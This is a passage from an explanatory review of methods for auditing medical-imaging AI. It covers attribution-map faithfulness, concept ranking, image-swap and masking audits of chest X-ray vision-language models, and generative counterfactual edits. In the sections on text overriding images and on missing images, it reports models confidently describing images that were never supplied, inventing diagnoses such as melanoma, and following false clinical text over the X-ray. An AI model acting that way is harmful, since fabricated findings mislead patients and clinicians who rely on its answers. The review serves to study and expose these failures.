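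α_k = (1/HW) Σ ∂f/∂A_k(u,v)

map(u,v) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(u,v))

The first sum runs over the cells and gives each feature a weight. The second runs over the features and gives each cell a value, with negative values set to zero. DenseNet-121 averages each feature over the grid and applies a linear formula to the averages. In such a network, the cell values before negatives are set to zero add up exactly to the score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map rearranges the score over the image, so it can't serve as an independent check on the decision.

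### Location, feature and effect

Readers of an attribution map usually want to know where in the image the evidence was, which feature the model used there, and whether the output would change without it. Maps are best suited to showing location. A bright patch on the map at the bottom of the lung could reflect fluid, a drain or the overall brightness of that area. In the glaucoma photographs that Sourget's group masked, the real sign and the possible shortcut were both in the optic disc.

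To find out whether the output depends on a region, an auditor has to change that region and run the model again. In a deletion test, the auditor hides the pixels with the highest attribution first and records how quickly the model's output score falls. An insertion test starts from a baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. It also warns that filling the hidden areas with a fixed value can distort the result.

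A map can move closer to the lesion without becoming more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours in 3,064 MRI slices. They also trained some of the networks to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped.

| | Ordinary training | With the additional goal |
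|---|---|---|
| Brightest point of the map is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total that is in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and did not change on a third. Both versions of the model classified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, although the map's brightest point was inside the tumour in less than 13% of those cases. Earlier researchers had shown that networks can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the rest of the image, so some of the maps that missed the tumour may have correctly shown what the model used.

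### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a model's decision should change if the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

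With integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomizing the top layers was about zero, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the image's outline remains in the map. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for an explanation.

The group also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

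Later work qualified the earlier results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed on a small network and synthetic images. The test can still identify a bad method. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) applied it to LeGrad, a method for transformers. Randomising the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the new maps correlated above 0.93 with the old ones.

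Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. The Grad-CAM maps from Chapagai's group passed easily. After the group randomised the final layer of DenseNet-121, the new maps had a correlation of just 0.03 with the originals. But the maps were a poor way to identify wrong diagnoses.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert images. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, and a separate group of three did the same to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and model, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark's. Its hit rate, which is how often the brightest point on the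 map falls inside the outline, was 29.4% lower.

The gap was largest for lung lesions, and generally for findings that were small, complex in shape or in several places at once. For tubes, wires and other support devices, the model's AUROC was 0.969, but the hit rate was only 0.357. This suggests that a map may be a poor way to spot a model using a drain as a shortcut. However, Grad-CAM overlapped more than the benchmark did for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis. In *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods*, Lanfredi (2022) also reported that, on one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched where radiologists looked about as well as radiologists matched each other.

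Saporta and colleagues note that they can't tell whether poor overlap comes from the model or the map. Good overlap is ambiguous too. The maps for *HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia model from 2026, covered over 70% of the annotated infection in 92.7% of 300 sampled X-rays, and clinicians rated their coherence 4.6 out of 5, but neither figure shows that the diagnosis depended on the infection. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested this dependence by covering each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn and recording how the score changed. In all three network designs, one way of computing maps agreed better with radiologists' boxes under a loose overlap criterion, but agreed less with the effects of covering the cells.

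### Can a map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital might show maps to doctors, hoping they will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested the assumption behind this. They trained DenseNet-121 and a transformer on NIH X-rays and tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. So the gap between maps and radiologists that Saporta's group found persists.

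For every finding that a model reported, they then measured how concentrated the map was on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

An even map has an E of 1. They used E to separate correct findings from false alarms, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNet-121.

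| X-rays from | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding E to a confidence-based detector calibrated at the NIH made almost no difference there and lowered its AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023. At the NIH, false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps than correct findings after adjusting for confidence, whereas in Hanoi correct findings had the more concentrated maps. Differences in the mix of findings at the two hospitals probably caused much of this reversal. LIME and SHAP produced broadly similar results.

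This is strong evidence against treating a plausible map as a sign that a diagnosis is correct. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because drains and pacemaker wires lie inside the chest, so attribution to them wouldn't lower E. A radiologist may also see more in a map than a single number can measure, and the study didn't test any readers.

Maps of vision-language models have problems too. These models are transformers, so many maps show their attention weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered 256 patches of each X-ray one at a time and compared how much covering each patch affected MedGemma-4B's answer with how much attention the model gave that patch. The rank correlation was −0.098 on Spanish X-rays and 0.061 on Vietnamese ones, so attention barely predicted which patches mattered. For LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was 0.137, but that model gave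 the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the patches had little effect for attention to predict.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched radiologists' outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did. They concluded that the problem lay in the vision-language models' heat maps, not in the measures used to judge them. However, the classifiers' maps were not always better than the vision-language models' maps. Grad-CAM on one classifier hit the radiologists' outline in 37.5% of cases, while maps that combined MedGemma's attention with gradients did so in 44% to 51%. The study's tables also do not report a correlation between the classifiers' maps and the effect of covering patches.

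### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test whether attribution maps expose shortcuts by building a model with a known shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. To confirm that a network used the tag, they added it to other test images and counted how many the network then reclassified as pre-puberty. They considered a network to be using the tag if it reclassified more than 85% of these images, and normal if it reclassified fewer than 10%.

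They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On this scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate resemblance.

| Method | Network uses the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network didn't use it. Adding the tag and counting how many answers changed distinguished the networks that used it from those that didn't far more clearly. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

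The group then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw only the predictions and had no warning about possible shortcuts gave the defective model a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Warning participants about shortcuts didn't change the median among those who saw the maps. The median fell to 2 only among people who received both the warning and a concept-based explanation, which showed how strongly the output responded to named features such as the tag. The task was recognising dog breeds, so radiologists examining X-rays might do better.

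### Ranking visual concepts

Concept-based explanations aim to show which feature a model used, but the auditor normally has to name the concepts in advance. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by testing thousands of words at once, including up to 20,000 common English words. The method has four steps.

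1. A separate network that matches images with text scores how well each word fits each image.
2. The auditor runs the images through the model under study, saves its representation at the last token, and fits a regularised linear formula that predicts a word's scores from the representations. The formula's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v_k for word k.
3. The word's importance is ψ_k = (1/N) Σ ∇f(a_i)·v_k, where a_i is the representation of image i, N is the number of images and f is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". This estimates how much the score would rise per unit if the auditor steered each representation slightly along v_k.
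4. The auditor repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose importance differs reliably from zero.

The first two steps amount to fitting a probe for every word, and the third tests whether the output is sensitive to the probe's direction. The ranking is more informative than the significance test in the last step, which is fairly easy to pass because with enough repetitions even a tiny importance will differ significantly from zero.

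Janizek and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to classify simple shapes, where they could measure each feature's true effect. The importance the method assigned to features had a correlation of 0.53 with their true effect. The method worked for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green, but failed for left and right and for top and bottom, which ordinary maps handle well. In a harder test, a feature was negatively correlated with a label in the training images but positively correlated with it in the test images. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated words with outputs.

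They then examined OpenFlamingo, an open model, on photographs of skin lesions. The words that raised the score for "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). Most of the images that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The ranking also suggested that with worked examples in the prompt, the ink would stop mattering for light-skinned patients but not for dark-skinned ones.

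To check this, the researchers painted four purple dots on artificial images of skin. The dots raised the score in the predicted cases and lost their effect on light skin when the prompt contained examples. Because the researchers changed the input directly, the result shows that the model uses such marks. Words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the score, and artificial images of faces and scalps also received lower scores than plain skin. Janizek and colleagues warn that cancers on these parts of the body could go undetected. That is possible, but the experiment didn't measure missed cancers because the artificial skin contained no lesions.

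For chest X-rays, the researchers had the model distinguish 200 normal images from 200 abnormal ones. One of the top concepts for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the best-matching images showed pacemaker wires, ECG leads and other devices. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, since the devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. However, they didn't test this by adding or removing wires, so the shortcut remains a plausible hypothesis. Patients with these devices also tend to have larger hearts and more fluid in their lungs, and the direction for "wiring" may partly reflect those differences.

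### False reassurance or useful leads

Critics of explanations worry mainly about doctors relying on them for individual patients. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues cautioned against requiring after-the-fact explanations for models that nobody can interpret directly. They said such explanations provide "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). Chapagai and colleagues report results that support this concern, and cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

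*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against such criticisms. The best practical argument for this position is that maps and concepts have led auditors to real shortcuts. Janizek and colleagues say early maps showed that X-ray models responded to the letters marking left and right, and their own ranking led them to the ink marks. Critics also accept this use. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws.

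The evidence favours that division. An auditor can follow up a suspicious map by changing the image, and if the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has wasted only one experiment. A doctor with a single patient usually has no way to run that experiment and may trust a map because it highlights the lung. Auditors can also be misled if they take unremarkable maps as a sign that nothing is wrong, since a model may depend on blur, scanner noise or brightness, none of which has a location for a map to highlight.

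## Swapping, hiding and editing the image

To follow up a suspicious attribution map, an auditor asks the same model the same question before and after changing one thing in the image. If the answer changes, it depended on something the alteration affected. As with changes inside a model, the auditor also needs a control, which here is an alteration that shouldn't matter.

The auditor can swap the image for another patient's, hide part of it, or edit it so that a finding appears or disappears. A swap uses real images, but the two patients differ in many ways besides the finding. An edit keeps the patient the same but produces an artificial image. These tests are especially useful for vision-language models, which also receive text and can often answer from the text alone.

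### An audit of eight systems

In June 2026, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues published the most thorough audit of this kind, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were vision-language models, and two were language models that received the question without the X-ray. The eighth, the vision-only reference, received the X-ray without the question. It consisted of one linear probe per finding on the features of RAD-DINO, an image model.

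The questions came from three sources:

- 452 asked about a finding that a radiologist had marked with a box on the X-ray, so the right answer was always Yes.
- 1,400 came from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR. For each of 13 findings, 50 X-rays showed it and 50 did not, and another 100 X-rays were normal.
- 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. In 576 of these, the sentence contained a planted error.

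For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the group replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the new X-ray had the same label for that finding, and in the other it had the opposite label. They then took the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray and computed two rates. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of these answers that changed when the label changed. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same when the new X-ray had the same label. The swap specificity premium combines them:

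premium = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The vision-only reference answered 1,337 questions correctly. It changed 59.5% of those answers after the opposite-label swap. After the same-label swap, it kept 82.3% and changed the other 17.7%. Its premium is the difference between the two rates of change, 41.8 points. The premium would be 100 for a perfect reader and 0 for a system that ignored the image.

| System | Changed, opposite label (%) | Changed, same label (%) | Premium | Balanced accuracy (%) |
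|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.3 |

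Balanced accuracy here is calculated on the 1,976 questions that nobody can answer reliably without the X-ray (1,400 for the reference, which can't read sentences). Gemma's premium differs slightly from the subtracted value because the researchers computed it only on questions that Gemma answered under every condition.

The group classed the first four systems as using the image, Mistral as unstable, and the other three as ignoring the image. They set the rule for these categories before running the opposite-label swap. Each system fell into the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, the Stanford collection.

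### Interpreting the premium

The four systems that use the image kept roughly half of their correct answers when the label changed. They could have ignored half of the images, or examined every image but often misread it.

The premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement X-rays, because each question gets one replacement with the finding and one without. A system with a balanced accuracy of 62.3% on new X-rays should therefore have a premium of about 2 × 62.3 − 100 = 24.6. Qwen, which had that balanced accuracy on the original X-rays, had a premium of 22.7. When a question set has equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding, balanced accuracy provides much of the same information as the swap. The swap adds more on sets like the 452 boxed X-rays, where every answer is Yes and balanced accuracy can't be computed.

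A positive premium also doesn't show which part of the image the system used. The replacements matched the original only on the label for one finding, so the answers of a system that detected chest drains would tend to match the label for pneumothorax. Premiums for the four systems ranged from 22.7 to 41.8 on the full test, and from 16.1 to 33.5 on 680 questions for which all three X-rays had the same view. Differences in view may therefore explain some of the apparent image use, although the smaller set also had a different mix of questions.

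### Accuracy without the image

LLaVA-Med answered Yes to all 2,513 questions for which it gave an answer. It scored 47.9% overall and 100% on the boxed X-rays, so a developer who tested it only on X-rays with findings would have seen no errors. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted version of the model without comparing it with the original software, so the fault may not lie entirely in the original model. They also ran Mistral in a compressed 4-bit version.

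Mistral answered Yes to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. Its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, and the confidence interval for its premium (−1.0 to 3.9) includes zero. Its stated probabilities may have contained slightly more information than its answers. Among X-rays that received the same question, the probabilities separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.569, compared with 0.661 to 0.763 for the systems that use the image.

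The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% overall, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral but only 3.3 points above the 52.0% that answering No to every question would score. The 55.3% excludes questions the control declined to answer, and counting those as wrong lowers it to 49.8%. On the boxed X-rays, the control scored 91.8%, and it scored 4.5 points above Gemma on the questions both answered, because it answered Yes to nearly every question about a finding. On questions that need the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the control's.

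The group also replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, or removed it. Whenever the three vision-language models that use the image answered a question about the noise or the cat, they answered No, so the only correct answers they kept were No. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about the cat and all of the questions without an image. Qwen answered without an image and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. The vision-only reference can't decline, and it answered Yes to 84.0% of the questions about the cat.

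Accuracy after removing the image depends on the model's default answer and how often that answer is correct. A model that defaults to No will appear to rely heavily on the image if most test cases are positive, and hardly at all if most are negative. The opposite-label swap avoids this problem because the model still receives a real X-ray.

### Hiding the marked region

Masking tests on conventional classifiers hid whole organs or backgrounds. In the 452 boxed X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues hid only the evidence for one finding by blacking out the radiologist's box. They defined the causal grounding rate as the share of correct answers that changed after this masking. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest.

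| System | Changed, box hidden (%) | Changed, control region hidden (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Many fewer answers changed when the control rectangle was in a far corner of the image (3.0% for Gemma, for example), so using a control in an unimportant place would have overstated how much the systems' answers depended on the box.

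The vision-only reference had the highest swap premium and the lowest grounding rate. Its answers followed the label but rarely depended on the marked region. It may instead use devices, other findings or the general appearance of the chest. Inaccurate boxes may also have lowered the grounding rate. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

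Radiologists' answers show that a low grounding rate is hard to interpret. Two radiologists read 100 of the boxed X-rays with and without the black rectangle. Although both were told to use whatever remained visible, one changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13.3%. A low rate can therefore mean that there is enough evidence outside the box to answer the question.

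The systems used the image much more for some findings than for others. The four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when they received an X-ray with the opposite label. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A system can therefore pass the audit overall even if its answers about atelectasis barely depend on the X-ray.

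Average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on the marked region. Qwen's was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 93.5% for those that didn't. The other systems showed the same pattern, so selecting the most confident answers would tend to discard those that relied on the region.

### Comparison with radiologists

The same two radiologists also answered questions about 200 original X-rays, half of them without the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. The systems that use the image mainly gave false alarms, answering Yes for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. The comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, because they viewed the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received them at 224 by 224.

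A second set of 80 X-rays, all with the finding, produced a very different ranking. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med, which always answers Yes, scored 100%. A high score on a test without healthy patients is therefore poor evidence that a model outperforms radiologists.

### When the text contradicts the image

The audit's questions contained almost no clinical information. In practice, a model may also receive a referral note or an earlier report, and false information in that text can override an image the model can interpret.

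*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, an early OpenAI vision-language model, on 945 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. The model scored 63% with image and text, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. The journal's readers scored 49%.

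The group then added misleading text to the 348 quizzes that the model had solved from the image alone. A wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague reduced accuracy from 100% to 27%, and an invented patient history pointing to another disease reduced it to 6.8%. Some of the 348 original answers were probably lucky guesses, but that can't explain the 6.8% result, which is far below the 20% that guessing would achieve. The experiment had no human comparison, and a doctor might also change a diagnosis after reading a detailed history that pointed to a different disease.

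Newer models show the same tendency. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text, half normal and half with one of five conditions. The models were asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table gives accuracy against the original patient's label.

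| Model | Original pair | Text replaced | Image replaced | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

High accuracy with a replaced image is a bad sign here, because it means the model stuck with the diagnosis in the text even though the X-ray now showed the opposite. MedGemma, which has medical training, did only slightly better. Replacing the text lowered its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.28, while replacing the image lowered it to 0.72.

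Following the text may be a sensible policy for a model that reads X-rays poorly. Suppose the text gives the right diagnosis 83% of the time and GPT-5's reading of the image is right 67% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the text is right with probability

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

The text also had an advantage in this test, because an automatic labeller had derived the correct answers from the radiology reports. Restrepo and colleagues sometimes call the text they supplied the report and sometimes the clinical history. If it was the full report, it would have largely contained the answer.

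This explains why a model might rely on the text by default, but not why the results hardly changed when the group instructed the models to give the image priority. The models also had to answer Yes or No, so they could not report that the image and the text didn't match, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

A report can also reduce a model's use of the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested models that answer questions about an X-ray when also given its report. On average across 14 findings, swapping the image changed fewer answers when the report was present than when it was absent, although the reverse was true for atelectasis and support devices.

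The choice of measure can hide the image's contribution. On a test in the same study with one question for each of 3,199 cases, always answering Yes would score 84.6%.

| Input besides the question | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report and image | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Image | 77.3% | 47.9% |
| Nothing | 84.6% | 50.0% |

Adding the image to the report raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy. The two scores imply that sensitivity rose from about 91% to 94% while specificity fell from about 95% to 87%. The image affected the answers mostly by increasing the number of Yes answers, which raises accuracy on a test where most correct answers are Yes.

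### Describing images that were never supplied

A model that relies on text may respond as if it had an image when it has none. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without attaching any image. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described the non-existent images more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

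The invented findings were often serious. The group asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five missing inputs, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart recording, a pathology slide and a skin photograph. Overall, the model reported diseases more often than normal results, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

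Across six image benchmarks, four leading models also kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images. These percentages overstate how much the text reveals, because they include lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on a microscopy benchmark with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing among five options leaves 41.5 and 23.8 points, so the model still kept 57% of its advantage over chance.

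Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without its images. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model trained on similar questions can therefore do well on this benchmark without seeing the images, though the vision-language models may not have answered the same way.

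They propose running each model without images and dropping every question that any model answers correctly. This removed 77% of the microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the rest was 15.4%, below chance. The filter is too strict to give a fair estimate of visual ability. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter discards many questions that do need the image. It also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The group recommends using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

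Medical licensing exams have the same weakness. *JMed48k* (2026) gave 20 models questions from Japanese exams with and without their images. On physician exam questions with images, the models were right both with and without the image 58.2% of the time, and the image corrected a wrong answer only 10.7% of the time. The image's contribution varied sevenfold between professions. Models without special medical training gained much more from images on the nursing exam, up to 31 percentage points for the open-source ones, so an exam can test image use if the text of its questions doesn't reveal the answer.

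### Newer frontier models

The frontier models (the most capable of their time) in these studies date from 2025. They still followed text that was relevant but wrong, and they still described missing images, but they were good at ignoring irrelevant text. Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five earlier reports to each case, most of them about other parts of the body, such as a knee or the brain. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Progress was uneven, however, and in the *Mirage* study some newer versions of a model described missing images more often than older versions did.

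A smaller test from June 2026 suggests that the problem persisted. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, gave six models a photograph of a skin infection around an insect bite, with a patient history that suggested Lyme disease. Qwen 3.6 chose the antibiotic for Lyme disease in all five runs. With the photograph alone, the six models chose the correct antibiotic in 21 of 30 runs, and four of them reversed their answer completely. This is one question on a vendor's own page, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how common it is.

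None of this evidence covers the strongest models of late 2026. The behaviour doesn't seem inevitable, since Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller model, declined every question about a missing X-ray in the June audit. But declining when there is no image is easier than detecting that a report belongs to another patient, so an auditor should run both tests on the exact model version a hospital will use.

### Adding a finding to an X-ray

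Image generators can come closer than swaps to changing only the disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short written instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass".

The tool combines Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, with RoentGen, a version of it trained on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a grid of numbers, and the tool adds random noise to them. A network then removes the noise step by step, guided by the instruction, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The amount of noise controls how far the new image can depart from the original, so there must be enough for the finding to appear but not so much that the image no longer shows the same patient.

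The group looked for shortcuts by editing X-rays that had no findings. They made six versions of each, adding an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema), fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They then compared four existing models' scores on the originals and the edits. A model that recognised each disease by its own signs would raise only the scores for the added finding and anything that medically accompanies it.

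All four models also raised their scores for other findings. In Ark+, the model with the fewest signs of shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. In another model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. The models seem to respond partly to signs of illness in general. But a change in percentile may overstate the practical effect, because a score can rise above those of many healthy patients without reaching the threshold for a diagnosis.

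Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real NIH X-rays and edited copies of them, and compared it with an existing model trained only on real NIH X-rays. On held-out NIH images, the new model's AUROC was higher by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the finding. On Spanish X-rays, it was higher for five of six findings, with the largest gain (0.11) for hernias, and slightly lower for lung masses. The gains on real Spanish X-rays are better evidence than the new model's improvement on the shortcut test. That test used the same generator as the edited training images, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the generator's style.

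The training also introduced a new error. Every edited image contained exactly one added finding, so the model learned to give lower scores to other findings when one was present. This could harm patients with several diseases, so the group suggests adding more than one finding per image.

### Letting the classifier direct the edit

With RoentMod, the auditor has to choose in advance which finding to add. Another approach uses a generator to alter an image until the classifier's output changes, and physicians then describe the differences.

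In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The generator produced versions of the same photograph that a classifier rated as more or less likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists identified the medically meaningful differences between them.

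The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), covers five classifiers. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as pigment patterns in the lesion, and partly on undesirable ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that the method could also work in radiology and pathology.

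Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar method that trains an image generator to work with a frozen classifier. The researchers applied it to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including some that predict race. In both methods, the generator may change several features at once, since it only has to shift the classifier's output. A dermatologist may notice that the skin looks pinker and the lesion darker, but can't tell from the pair of images how much each change affected the output. To find out, the auditor still has to change one feature alone and run the classifier again.

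### Unintended changes and artificial images

The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that the edit may change more than the auditor asked for, and RoentMod's edits often did. Cooke and colleagues had a radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 edited X-rays without knowing the editing instructions. They saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images for the six conditions used in the shortcut test. The figures for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, so the group left both out of the test. But the readers also reported an enlarged heart in 92% of images with added oedema and in 35% to 50% of images with each of the other findings.

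Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and oedema, so that combination makes medical sense. An enlarged heart in a third or more of the images with a hernia or a lung mass is harder to justify. If the edit has enlarged the heart, a model that raises its score for an enlarged heart is correct, and the test would wrongly count this as a shortcut. Unrequested changes to the heart less easily explain why scores for other findings, such as hernias, also rose.

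The images may also look artificial, and the model may respond to this. The readers judged 93% of the 800 edited X-rays to be realistic, and 97% of another 504 that the group mixed with real ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones.

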